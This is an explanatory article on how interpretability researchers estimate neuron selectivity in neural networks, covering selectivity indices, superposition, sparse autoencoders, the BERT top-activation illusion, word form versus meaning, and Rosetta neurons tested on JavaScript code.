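# Proxies for measuring how selective a neuron is

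## What neuron selectivity is and why it must be estimated

The selectivity of a neuron in an artificial neural network is the degree to which it responds to one feature of the input and not to others. A neuron that fires only on striped textures is highly selective, unlike one that fires on stripes, car doors and printed text. Selectivity matters in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, because a selective neuron is easy to interpret, since its feature is probably present when it fires. For most networks, though, nobody has a list of the features the network uses, so researchers estimate selectivity from proxies, which are stand-ins they can observe.

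The idea of selectivity comes from neuroscience. In a comparison of neuroscience and interpretability methods, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the classic procedure, which is to pick a cell and map the inputs that make it respond. For a continuous property, such as the angle of an edge, the result is a tuning curve, which plots the cell's response against the property. The extreme case is the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that fires when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. Neuroscientists have found cells close to this, including one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They call the opposite case, in which a cell responds to several things, mixed selectivity.

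Such claims are hard to establish in a living brain. One participant had a cell that fired for pictures of Jennifer Aniston, but the experimenters had shown that person only about 100 images. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites an estimate that between 50 and 150 other images would also have made the cell fire. This part of the problem is easier in artificial networks, because a researcher can run a whole dataset through the network and record every neuron.

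### Neurons, features and directions

Most large models today are Transformers. A Transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write the first half of an MLP layer as

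$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W_{\text{in}}$ a matrix of weights, $b_{\text{in}}$ a vector of biases and $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function. Each coordinate of $m$ is one neuron, and the number in that coordinate is the neuron's activation for that token. A common choice of $\phi$, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron stays silent until its weighted input is large enough. The second half of the layer multiplies $m` by another matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, and adds the result to the hidden state. A neuron therefore has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine what its firing contributes. In a convolutional network, an older design for images, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel. A channel is one small filter that slides across the image and produces a grid of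 activations, one for each location.

It makes sense to study individual neurons because $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, lack one. If we multiplied them by an invertible matrix and undid the change in the next layer's weights, the model would behave identically, but the individual coordinates would mean something different. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity makes features more likely to align with single neurons, although they often do not.

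"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues settled, loosely, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They also considered two other definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a model has discovered and people have not, such as a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature inside the model should change the corresponding behaviour. The working sense behind all of these definitions is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a stripe texture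 or JavaScript code.

Models seem to represent many features as directions in activation space, the space whose axes are the neurons of a layer. Suppose that feature 1 is present with strength $x_1$ and has the direction $d_1$, that feature 2 has strength $x_2$ and direction $d_2$, and so on. The layer's activation vector is then

$$x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + x_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Every direction has one entry per neuron. The activation of neuron 7 is $x_1$ times the seventh entry of $d_1$, plus $x_2$ times the seventh entry of $d_2$, and so on, so the seventh entries completely describe the neuron's tuning. If only one of them is nonzero, neuron 7 is monosemantic: it responds to one coherent feature. If several unrelated features have sizeable entries, it is polysemantic. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples,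 including features that interact nonlinearly.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Sharing causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. If features are sparse, so that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together and interference stays low.

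Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. An axis can be at right angles to at most one of the pentagon's five directions, so each dimension helps represent at least four features.

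Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues note that the existence of such neurons does not prove it. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

If features are directions that span multiple neurons, one can try to recover those directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises the reconstruction error and, in the basic version, the sum of the entries' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry is called a latent, and its direction in the decoder is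 a candidate feature direction. Many latents are much more monosemantic than the neurons they come from.

### Scoring neurons when the features are known

Selectivity is simplest to measure when the experimenter defines the features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) did this with very small networks. Each input began as a list of 512 numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so an average input had eight active features. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 numbers into 64, and the network had to recover the original list through a single layer of neurons.

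To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues fed in one feature at a time at full strength. With $h_i(F_j)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is present, the score is the strongest response to a single feature divided by the sum of the responses to all of them:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, h_i(F_j))}$$

The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to handle neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a cutoff they called arbitrary. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Networks they trained at lower learning rates did the task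 equally well with far more polysemantic neurons, so a model's performance alone doesn't indicate how selective its neurons are.

Image classifiers come with no list of features, but they do come with class labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed an index from neuroscience that uses the labels instead. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, after averaging over the grid if the unit was a convolutional channel, and computed

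$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average in every class and 1 for a unit that is active in one class only. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low, and that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general. The gap between the two is real. A neuron that responds to stripes fires on zebras and tigers alike and scores below a neuron that fires on zebras alone, though each may respond to a single feature.

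Morcos and colleagues also found that the index poorly predicted how much a network's performance fell when they silenced a unit. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then trained networks for or against class selectivity. They could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in one network without losing accuracy, while increasing it hurt performance in every network they tried.

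Even with a complete list of features, a single score leaves a good deal open. Take ten classes, treat them as the features, and compare two units:

| Unit | Average activation | Class selectivity index | Toy-model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 on one class, 0.1 on each of the other nine | (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.5 |
| Q | 1 on each of two classes, 0 on the other eight | (1 − 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.8 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |

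P has one preferred class and responds faintly to all the others, while Q has two preferred classes and is silent otherwise. Most people would call P a noisy detector of one thing and Q a clean detector of two. Their scores are identical because both formulas use only the top response and the total of the rest, not how that total is spread over the other classes. For ten classes, the index is a fixed function of the ratio $r$, namely $(10r - 1)/(8r + 1)$, so agreement between the index and the ratio adds no evidence. The index also rises as classes are added. A unit like Q that is equally active on two classes out of 1,000 scores 0.998 on the index and still 0.5 on the ratio.

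Class averages can also hide how many images of a class a unit misses. A unit that fires on a tenth of the images in one class, and on no other image, scores a perfect 1 on the index while missing nine in ten images of that class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports that different selectivity measures gave different results for the same units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and that a measure based on class averages was misleadingly high. The most selective units missed many images of their class, fired on many images outside it, or both.

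### Why real models lack this reference

Researchers can't compute the toy-model ratio for a real model because they have neither a list of its features nor inputs that each contain only one feature. A photograph of a zebra, for example, contains stripes, legs, grass and daylight, and no one knows which of these the model represents separately.

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are the nearest thing to a list of a network's features, but the list depends on how the SAE is trained. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. The list also changes with the SAE's size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs. They found that the latents of a large SAE often break down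 into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so a larger SAE does not simply give a more complete list of the same basic items. To check an SAE against the true features, researchers have to build a model whose features they already know. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model with 16,384 feature directions fixed in advance.

Whether a neuron is monosemantic also depends on how finely one divides the features, a deeper difficulty that a better SAE would not obviously remove. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" but polysemantic if the features are species. If its responses to cats and dogs are equal, the toy-model ratio gives the same neuron a score of 1 when the feature list has a single entry for mammals and 0.5 when it has an entry for each species.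 Calling it a mammal neuron would also require testing whether it fires on other mammals, such as horses and whales. Unit Q may be a similar case, since its two classes could share a feature that the labels don't name.

One response is to ask whether the things that activate a neuron are related. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates "faceted" neurons, which fire for several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, from polysemantic ones, which fire for unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. The paper describes this distinction as subjective for now, because nobody has defined what it means for two things to share a meaning. Human judgment may also overcount polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues allow that a model may consistently use concepts with no natural description in human terms, and a neuron for such a concept would look polysemantic to anyone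 who inspected it.

### Four proxies

Dravid and colleagues name four proxies that researchers have used when feature directions are unknown. Top-activating examples are the dataset inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so they show what it responds to at the upper end of its range. Output-space projection compares a neuron's output weights with the model's vectors for the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. A statistic such as excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, then summarises how far the neuron favours a few of them. Activation maps show where in an image a neuron fires, and researchers can score the overlap with a labelled object by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Evaluation by a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, usually starts from a neuron's activations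 on images, and the model then judges whether those images share one feature.

Output-space projection needs no dataset because it uses the neuron's weights, which don't change with the input. Top-activating examples, activation maps and vision-language model assessments all depend on the inputs a researcher chooses, so a neuron can look selective just because the dataset lacks other inputs that would make it fire.

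## The top ten sentences for a BERT neuron

A neuron's top-activating examples can support several incompatible descriptions of it, depending on which dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. For novels, the examples in the paper show a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

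### Neurons and random directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT to find out how common this was. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input. The researchers represented each sentence by the marker's final-layer vector and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

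They also ranked the sentences along random directions. A sentence's score along a direction $v$ is the dot product $v \cdot e_s$, where $e_s$ is the vector for sentence $s$. When $v$ has a 1 in position 221 and zeros everywhere else, the score is the activation of neuron 221. A random $v$ mixes all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions, so there is no reason to expect the model to use it for anything in particular.

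Two of the researchers annotated each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. They counted any shared property, such as a topic or a similar length, as a pattern.

| The ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Mean number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
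| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

A neuron's top-activating sentences have more in common than random sentences do. But random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns as often as single neurons did, and those patterns covered as many of the top ten sentences. A coherent top ten is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit of the model. The patterns also changed with the corpus. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have shown one.

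The sample is small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the paper reports no confidence intervals. The counts in the table give the usual 95% intervals of 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore secure, but the study could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen points between neurons and random directions.

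Requiring two annotators to agree also made a large difference. Counting each verdict separately, annotators found a pattern in 19 of their 58 readings of random sentences, or 33%. Someone who inspects neurons without a second annotator should expect to see a pattern in about a third of random lists.

### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to narrow datasets, to the way BERT groups similar sentences, and to annotator error.

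Each corpus covers a narrow slice of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector, with high accuracy for most of the four corpora, so they occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore lie in a different place for each corpus. This explains why the patterns in a neuron's top sentences differ between corpora, but it doesn't explain why those sentences show patterns at all.

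Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the shared topic among the top sentences to local clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so questions about maths sit near each other, as do questions about songs. The sentences farthest along an arbitrary direction are at the edge of the cloud of sentences and are often close together. They share a topic because they are close together, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic.

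They tested this by comparing two sets of similarities for each direction: those among its top ten sentences, and those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If clustering produces the pattern, the two distributions should overlap. They measured the overlap by intersection over union, applied to histograms instead of image regions. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004), although the difference was not significant at the 5% level in two of the four corpora. The difference supports a role for clustering, but with both averages very low on a scale that runs to 1, it hardly establishes the paper's stronger claim that the patterns arise primarily from clustering.

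Unusual sentences add to the effect. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. Several neurons responded most strongly to nested quotation marks, which neuron 221's song questions also contain. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

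The third cause is that people see patterns where there may be none. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

BERT may still have stable directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, so some relationships hold across corpora, but most of those found in one do not. Top tens are also a poor way to find stable directions, because a direction that combines ten concepts might have one sentence for each in its top ten and show no pattern.

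### Do more diverse texts solve the problem?

The study covers one older model and includes only an informal look at two earlier layers. The neurons it examines are coordinates of the hidden state, not of an MLP layer, so the usual reason to expect features to line up with single neurons does not apply directly. MLP neurons might do better against random directions in their own activation space, but the experiment does not test this.

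Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their work on the GPT-2 and Pythia language models may avoid the illusion. They studied next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the vector for one vocabulary token, and expected such neurons to promote that token in any context. They also took their prompts from The Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. Each neuron's top 20 prompts came from at least two parts of The Pile, and most often from four.

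The output weights are the stronger half of this argument because they do not depend on the choice of texts. Diverse texts help less. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top tens from every pair of corpora and found that their activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence in the other. Pooling such a pair would have produced a top ten from only one corpus. The reader would have seen one consistent pattern and missed the other among the weaker activations. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

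*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends choosing the dataset carefully or confirming an explanation on several datasets. Pooling datasets is still common. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines chat conversations with web text to study neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, but it also counts how many distinct concepts each neuron responds to, so it does not assume that one description is enough.

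### Dataset dependence in newer models

Much of the recent evidence is about the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers usually describe these latents by the same method. A language model reads a latent's top-activating texts and writes a description, then a second model call tests how well that description predicts when the latent fires.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the four-corpus comparison in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They described the same latents using The Pile, a second web corpus called C4, Wikipedia and computer code. One latent in Pythia-160M looked like a detector of product and service descriptions on three of these corpora, but of disclosures and directives on Wikipedia. They also ranked latents by how well the descriptions predicted their activations. Under one standard score, the ten best latents on one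 corpus overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance, both in Pythia-160M and in the larger Apertus-8B. Under a second score, the overlaps were four and nine times chance.

Some of this may be real specialisation, since a latent for legal notices will behave differently on legal and encyclopedic text. That explanation works less well for The Pile and C4, which are both general web text and still gave unstable scores. Noise is a bigger complication. When van der Ben and colleagues kept the corpus fixed and drew a different set of ten examples from a latent's top 100, the rankings changed about as much. For one latent, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions whose scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

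The descriptions are better evidence of dataset dependence. In Pythia-160M, descriptions of the same latent had an average similarity of 0.84 across corpora and 0.89 across draws from a single corpus, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In Apertus-8B, the averages were 0.82 and 0.88. Changing the corpus altered the descriptions more than redrawing the examples did, but not drastically.

Some descriptions do carry over to other datasets. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used latent descriptions written from one corpus of chat conversations to classify documents from other datasets. For an SAE trained on a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was similar across three datasets with different content. This SAE outperformed one trained on an 8-billion-parameter model only on data related to its own training texts.

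Random baselines have also been hard to beat with SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values and trained the rest. With a frozen encoder, each latent's activation depends on a random direction, much as in the BERT experiment. About 30% of these latents still had descriptions that scored above 0.7. SAEs with frozen or constrained parts averaged as much as 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues caution that the remaining parts still learned from data, and that an SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse in a separate test of how precisely its latents could control a model's behaviour.

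Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further and randomised the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs trained on these random models received description scores similar to those for trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) made the same comparison on Pythia-1B and found only a slight advantage for the trained model. The trained model did clearly better on a test of whether a few latents could identify a named property of the text, so the weakness lies mainly in judging latents by their descriptions. One likely reason random models score so well is that their activations still depend on the input word, and a list of sentences that share a word looks coherent.

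### Word form or meaning

Even when a pattern holds across datasets, it can be hard to tell whether the neuron responds to a word or to its meaning. Neuron 221 was similarly ambiguous, since Bolukbasi and colleagues could describe its Wikipedia sentences either as being about historical events or as beginning with a date.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined the problem using words with several senses, such as "bank". A neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside looks polysemantic if the features are meanings. If the feature is the written word, the same neuron is monosemantic. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and compared the MLP activations at those words in four kinds of sentence pair:

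| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

Across nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap as a ratio:

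$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{synonyms}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{unrelated words}}}$$

where each $M$ is the average similarity for that kind of pair. Above zero, a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. The ratio fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, so word form matters less in later layers but still outweighs meaning.

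They then looked for individual neurons that detect word forms. A neuron counted as a form detector for a word if it fired at a consistent level whenever the word appeared and much less for other words. Separately, they measured how well each neuron distinguished two senses, A and B:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the neuron's average activations for the two senses, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of its activations within a sense. They called neurons scoring below 0.5 sense-blind and those scoring above 2 sense-selective. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

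Ait Hou and Hwa present this as a check that avoids circularity, because they chose the form detectors without using the sense labels. Their choice still somewhat favours neurons that don't distinguish between senses. A neuron that fires strongly for one sense of "bank" and weakly for the other responds inconsistently to the word, so it ranks lower as a form detector. The 0.5 cutoff is also noisy with only about ten sentences per sense. A neuron with no preference would score above it roughly a quarter of the time, and one with a small real preference would often score below it.

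Ait Hou and Hwa trained simple probing classifiers to identify a word's sense from the activations of one group of neurons at a time. Accuracy was 91.1% with sense-selective neurons, 41.9% with sense-blind neurons and 68.9% with random ones. With every group, classifiers identified the word itself about 85% of the time. Some of the gap in sense accuracy follows from how they formed the groups, but the random neurons weren't selected for sense, so their result suggests that many neurons carry a little information about meaning.

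In an ablation test, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons per group with their average values and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well:

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
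| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for one sense mainly hurt predictions for that sense, while removing sense-blind neurons had little effect on either sense. The evidence is much stronger for sense B than for sense A. On sense A sentences, removing random neurons changed perplexity more than removing the sense A neurons did, though in the opposite direction. The difference was clearer in GPT-2's accuracy at telling senses apart, which fell by eight percentage points without the sense-selective neurons and by less than one point without the sense-blind ones.

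It is less certain how many apparently polysemantic neurons are really word detectors. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged GPT-2 neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They regard this as a conservative lower bound. SAEs did not remove the ambiguity. Among the latents active for words with several senses, between 18% and 36% responded similarly to both senses, and an SAE with four times as many latents did no better.

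One of those latents fired on 47.5% of all inputs and was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Its automatic label described it as a detector of intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a latent that fires for so many unrelated words cannot be a detector of any one of them. For a latent whose top examples share a single word, Ait Hou and Hwa recommend testing it on sentences that use the word in another sense.

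## Two JavaScript neurons and the activations below the top

Top-activating examples cover only a small part of the range over which a neuron fires, so they can be misleading even when the dataset is good. For example, an annotating language model labelled two neurons in layer 16 of the language model Pythia-6.9B as JavaScript-related after reading the contexts in The Pile that activated them most strongly. Dravid and colleagues then used each neuron on its own to pick JavaScript functions out of a corpus of code in six programming languages. One neuron recovered almost all of them, and the other did hardly better than random choice. Only the first is a Rosetta neuron, meaning that its activations match those of a neuron in an independently trained model.

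### How to find a Rosetta neuron

Dravid and colleagues run the same inputs through two models and compare every MLP neuron in one with every MLP neuron in the other. For language models, the inputs are about 10 million tokens from The Pile. Two models may split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers cut it only where both models have a token boundary. They then average each neuron's activations within each piece. The similarity of neuron $u$ in one model and neuron $v$ in the other is the Pearson correlation

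$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{u_t - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} \cdot \frac{v_t - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the activations on piece $t$, $N$ is the number of pieces, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall together exactly, even if one has much larger activations than the other.

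A pair counts as a match only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour. Suppose neuron 12 in the first model has its highest correlation, 0.6, with neuron 40 in the second. If neuron 40 has a correlation of 0.8 with neuron 7 in the first model, neurons 12 and 40 are not a match.

Two checks suggest that the matches are not an artefact of the procedure. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with model size. In trained networks, when Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that they lined up with the wrong pieces of text, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

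There is also a theoretical reason to expect Rosetta neurons to be selective. Suppose that a neuron's activation is the sum of one feature, which both models share, and interference from other features, which each model mixes in its own way. Let $s$ be the variance due to the shared feature divided by the variance due to everything else. If $s$ is the same in both models, the formula that Dravid and colleagues derive for the correlation between the two neurons reduces to

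$$\frac{s}{1 + s}$$

The correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from the shared feature. A 90% share gives a correlation of 0.9, and a 50% share gives 0.5. Neurons that mostly carry one feature are therefore easier to match.

The argument fails if two models mix features in the same way. A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" could closely match a neuron in another model that has also learned to detect the written word. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's nearest neighbours even if they are only weakly correlated. A match is therefore a reason to suspect selectivity, but selectivity still has to be tested separately. Dravid and colleagues report that Rosetta neurons also look more selective on a vocabulary-based statistic and when assessed with a vision-language model.

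### Filtering code with a single neuron

The JavaScript experiment tests selectivity against known labels. Its corpus, CodeSearchNet, contains functions from public GitHub repositories in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP. The training set has 58,025 JavaScript functions, which contain about 16 million tokens, roughly 6% of the set's total.

Dravid and colleagues chose both neurons before using this corpus. They considered the Rosetta neurons whose top 20 contexts in The Pile had a JavaScript-related label, and picked the one with the highest average activation over those contexts, after normalisation. They chose the non-Rosetta neuron by the same rule, from the same layer. To filter the code, they scored each function by a neuron's average activation over its tokens and kept the highest-scoring functions, up to a total of 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript subset.

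The F1 score measures how well such a selection recovers the target. It combines precision $P$, the share of the selection that is JavaScript, with recall $R$, the share of all the JavaScript that is in the selection:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here the selection and the target are the same size, so precision and recall are nearly equal and F1 is close to both. A score of 0.09 means about 9% of the selected code was JavaScript.

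Dravid and colleagues also trained GPT-2, in its 1.5-billion-parameter version, on each selection. This model had seen little code before. They then measured its perplexity on 3,291 JavaScript functions that it had not seen, where lower is better:

| Training data | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | n/a | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron's selection | 0.09 | 3.23 |
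| Rosetta neuron's selection | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The true JavaScript subset | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron's selection was almost as good for training as the true subset. The other neuron's selection was only 9% JavaScript, yet it closed about 62% of the perplexity gap between random functions and the true subset. Dravid and colleagues print three functions from that selection, two in PHP and one in JavaScript, and suggest that the neuron responds to web-programming syntax more broadly. PHP and JavaScript share a lot of syntax, so training on one probably helps with the other. F1 is therefore a better measure of selectivity than perplexity, which reflects how useful the selected code was for training.

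The experiment covers one pair of neurons and one target language, so it does not show how large the gap between Rosetta and other neurons typically is. The selection also somewhat favoured the Rosetta neuron, which was the strongest JavaScript candidate among all the model's Rosetta neurons, while the other was the strongest non-Rosetta candidate in that one layer.

Averaging over whole functions matters too. A neuron might fire strongly on a few tokens that occur only in JavaScript and weakly on many tokens in PHP. Its top contexts would all be JavaScript, but a PHP function could have a higher average. Ranking functions by their single strongest activation might have given the non-Rosetta neuron a better F1. The switch from The Pile to CodeSearchNet could also explain some of the difference, since the patterns in a neuron's top examples can change with the dataset.

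The 0.98 shows only that the Rosetta neuron separates JavaScript from the five other programming languages in CodeSearchNet. The dataset contains no TypeScript (an extension of JavaScript) and no ordinary prose, so the neuron might fire on either. Still, the two neurons had the same kind of label from their top contexts but behaved very differently over a full corpus, so the label was not enough to tell them apart.

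### Purity at the top and overall

Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 functions, of which 620 are JavaScript, including all of the top 20. Its purity, the share of activating functions that are JavaScript, is 100% in the top 20, 6.0% below the top 20 (600 out of 9,980), and 6.2% overall.

If 6% of the corpus is JavaScript, the fact that this neuron fired is almost no evidence of which language a function is written in, but an activation as strong as those in its top 20 is strong evidence. The label "JavaScript neuron" therefore fits its strongest activations but describes its usual behaviour poorly.

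How much the weaker activations matter depends on their size, because a neuron adds its output weights to the hidden state in proportion to its activation. Suppose that the activation is 10 on each of the top 20 functions and the same low value on all the others:

| Activation on each of the other 9,980 functions | Total activation | Part from JavaScript | JavaScript share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,190 | 500 | 9.6% |
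| 0.01 | 299.8 | 206 | 69% |

Both rows have the same purity figures, but most of the first neuron's contribution to the model comes from code in other languages, while most of the second's comes from JavaScript. The second neuron's weak activations could be the low-level interference expected from superposition. A count of the inputs that activate a neuron therefore needs to be reported with the strength of those activations.

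### A bias that the strongest images hid

A neuron's mid-range activations can also reveal something that its highest activations don't show. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small image classifier to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. They biased the training set so that position indicated the shape in about 60% of the images, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

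They then ranked images by the activation of the output neuron for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. They also drew six images at random from those with activations around zero, where the neuron's output changes sign. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. The network had partly learned to treat "on the left" as evidence for "square", but this couldn't be seen from the top images or from test accuracy. At this level of bias, the classifier did slightly better than an unbiased one on test images where shape and position were unrelated.

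If position added a fixed amount to the neuron's activation, large squares on the left should have come first. Position may therefore matter mainly when the evidence about shape is weak, though a dozen images are too few to be sure.

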